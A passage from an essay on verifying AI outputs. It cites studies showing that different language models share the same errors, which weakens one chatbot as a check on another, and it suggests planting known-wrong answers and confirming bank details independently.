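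Finally, a person may check an AI against a source that makes the same errors, such as a second chatbot. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

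Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. This is a more serious version of Hardwig's point about asking one expert to vouch for another. If shared errors halved both catch rates in the invoice example, the checked AI would cost 225, which is still better than no check but more than twice the cost of the person working alone.

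Users can test whether a checker shares the AI's errors by planting a few answers they know are wrong and seeing whether the checker approves them. A human checker can also share the AI's errors if she reads its answer before forming her own. The bookkeeper would do better to look up the supplier's phone number in her own records and call to confirm the bank details.
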